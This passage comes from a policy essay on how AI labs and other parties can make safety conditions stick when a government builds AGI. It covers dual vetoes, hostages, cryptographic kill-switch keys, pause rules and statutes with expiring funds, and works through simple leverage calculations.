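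The state could also put something of its own at risk. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes how business partners support a deal with "hostages", valuable things they lose if they cheat. A government might deposit money with a neutral bank, or put some of the project's computing power in a country that could switch it off. The best hostage is valuable to the state but worthless to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to invent a breach. The holder may not carry out the threat, but an automatic rule helps by taking the decision away from them. For example, the bank could be required to pay the money to a charity as soon as the board certifies a breach.

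### Separate companies and a dual veto

A lab should lose leverage more slowly if it supplies the state as a separate company than if it becomes part of the state. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, with shares open to investors around the world. Bostrom thinks this would create a kind of dual veto, because the government could halt development until the company met a safety standard, and the company could decline to build something the government wanted. A state project would need only the government's agreement.

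For the conditions to last, the government would have to make large concessions at signing. It would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force out foreign shareholders, ideally in laws and treaties. The company would keep some data centers and model weights abroad, beyond the reach of a seizure at home. Bostrom also suggests giving cryptographic keys to a group of countries. Each country would regularly send a signed message to the American data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines. Hastings-Woodhouse would cut a state project's data centers off from outside networks to keep spies out, but notes that this rules out a remote switch. A state may therefore have to choose between the two protections.

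Two vetoes are better than one only if the company and the government would refuse different things. Suppose the government would approve 60% of risky training runs and the company 50%. If they judged independently, 30% would go ahead. If the company approved only runs that the government also approved, 50% would go ahead. Bostrom expects profit to be a major motive for the company, and concedes that when several companies compete, one may build what another refuses to build.

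Bostrom also admits that AGI companies might be more vulnerable to seizure than defense contractors, which protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts. AI companies employ few people for their size, and the public may blame them for lost jobs. He proposes making many powerful people shareholders. They would have good reason to defend the company's property, but some might oppose a long pause just as strongly.

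### A pause rule written three ways

A rule might require training to stop if the estimated chance of causing a catastrophe passes 1%. Suppose officials see a 50% chance that the rule will ever apply, expect a pause to last four months, and value each month of training at 10 units. When they sign, their expected loss from the rule is 0.5 × 4 × 10, or 20. Once the estimate passes 1%, the rule applies and the expected loss doubles to 40, so the rule is hardest to keep when it is needed.

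Suppose that day comes in month 10, when the lab's leverage has fallen to 12. If the rule is only a published promise, officials who break it face some embarrassment and a few resignations, which they count as a loss of 5. A contract term adds a 50% chance of a court award that they would count as a loss of 10, so the total expected loss is 10.

The strongest way to make a safety condition last is a statute that funds training one year at a time and releases each quarter's money only after an outside board certifies that the project has met the condition. Suppose officials value the money at 50 and expect a breach to cause them embarrassment they would rate at 5. If they see a 70% chance that a breach would lose them all the money, the statute adds 35 to their expected loss from a breach, raising it from 5 to 40.

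| Form of the rule | Leverage (D) | Penalty (P) | Total | Survives at a cost of 20? | Survives at a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 12 | 5 | 17 | No | No |
| Contract term | 12 | 10 | 22 | Yes | No |
| Statute with expiring funds | 12 | 40 | 52 | Yes | Yes |

The contract looks sound until the danger appears, and it also depends on someone noticing a breach. If the chance of that is 50%, the total of 22 falls to 11, and the contract fails even before the estimate passes 1%. A breach of the statute would be harder for officials to hide, because they need the board's certificate to get the money.

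The statute's own weakness is that it depends on Congress. If officials saw only a 30% chance of losing the money, perhaps because their allies had won an election, the total would fall to 32 and the rule would fail. Officials might also find money elsewhere in the Pentagon's budget. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran, 2018) describes a 2011 law that capped federal spending for ten years and set automatic cuts as the penalty for exceeding the caps. Later Congresses repeatedly raised the caps.

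Officials could also avoid the pause without breaking the rule, by producing an estimate of 0.9%. Someone outside the project should therefore make the estimate, using tests chosen in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests testing whether a model can guide an amateur through designing and using a biological weapon from start to finish. Clear evidence that nobody could develop reliable tests in time would also be a reason to pause.

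A rule can also weaken because nobody updates it. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) study how a policy's effects change when circumstances change but its rules do not. A limit based on computing power would loosen every year as developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less of it. To counter this, the board could be allowed to tighten the limit on its own, while only Congress could relax it.

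A president would almost certainly want an exception that applied if China pulled ahead. Companies have wanted similar exceptions, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its own safeguards if a less careful developer was outpacing it. A holder could accept an exception if the board had to confirm the evidence and each use expired after 30 days. Without those limits, officials could invoke it whenever they wanted to keep training.

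### What to ask for first

Officials accept burdens more readily while a state project still looks unlikely, so the period before the decision is a good time to get a demanding principle into law, such as a requirement that an outside board approve large training runs. Once the president has decided on a project, those with leverage should use most of it to secure enforcement, especially through a statute, an expiry date and a board that officials cannot easily bypass. The first agreement should also include reporting channels and risk monitoring, which will probably take little leverage to obtain.

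A milder condition can do more good than a strict one if it lasts longer. Suppose a holder could get either a strict rule that puts a burden of 30 on the state, with no penalty for breaking it, or a milder rule with a burden of 15 and a penalty of 10. If leverage falls as it did in the month-by-month example, the strict rule lasts three months and the milder one lasts 24. Even if the milder rule does only half as much good per month, it does four times as much good in total.

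This reasoning has a limit, because some rules are too weak to do any good. A pause rule that applied only when the estimated chance of catastrophe passed 30% could last for decades without making anyone safer. Holders should decide before the talks, when nobody is yet pressing them to compromise, which version would be too weak to sign.

### When holding out makes things worse

A careful lab that insists on a condition may lose the work to a less careful one, so the safer it is than its rivals, the more reluctant it should be to walk away. Suppose a lab believes that a state project would carry a 4% risk of catastrophe using its models without a pause rule, 2% using them with one, and 6% using another supplier's models. Insisting on the rule makes sense only if the lab has a better than even chance of winning it. If the risk with the other supplier were only 4.5%, a chance above 20% would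 be enough.

That conclusion is suspiciously convenient for a lab that wants the contract, and every lab can tell itself it is the careful one. The calculation also leaves out the effect on later bargains. If labs always give in for fear of being replaced, officials will learn they never have to offer anything.

Long negotiations can be dangerous too. A lab may need government help to protect its weights from foreign spies, and the weights stay exposed while the two sides argue. The lab could sign a security agreement at once and leave the safety conditions for the main contract. It could also offer its models under interim terms for 90 days, with access ending unless both sides agreed on permanent terms. Intelsat's members also started with interim terms, though on a much longer timetable. The two sides might keep extending the interim terms until the state has learned to manage without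 the lab, so a lab that offers them should keep the weights on its own servers until the permanent terms are in force.
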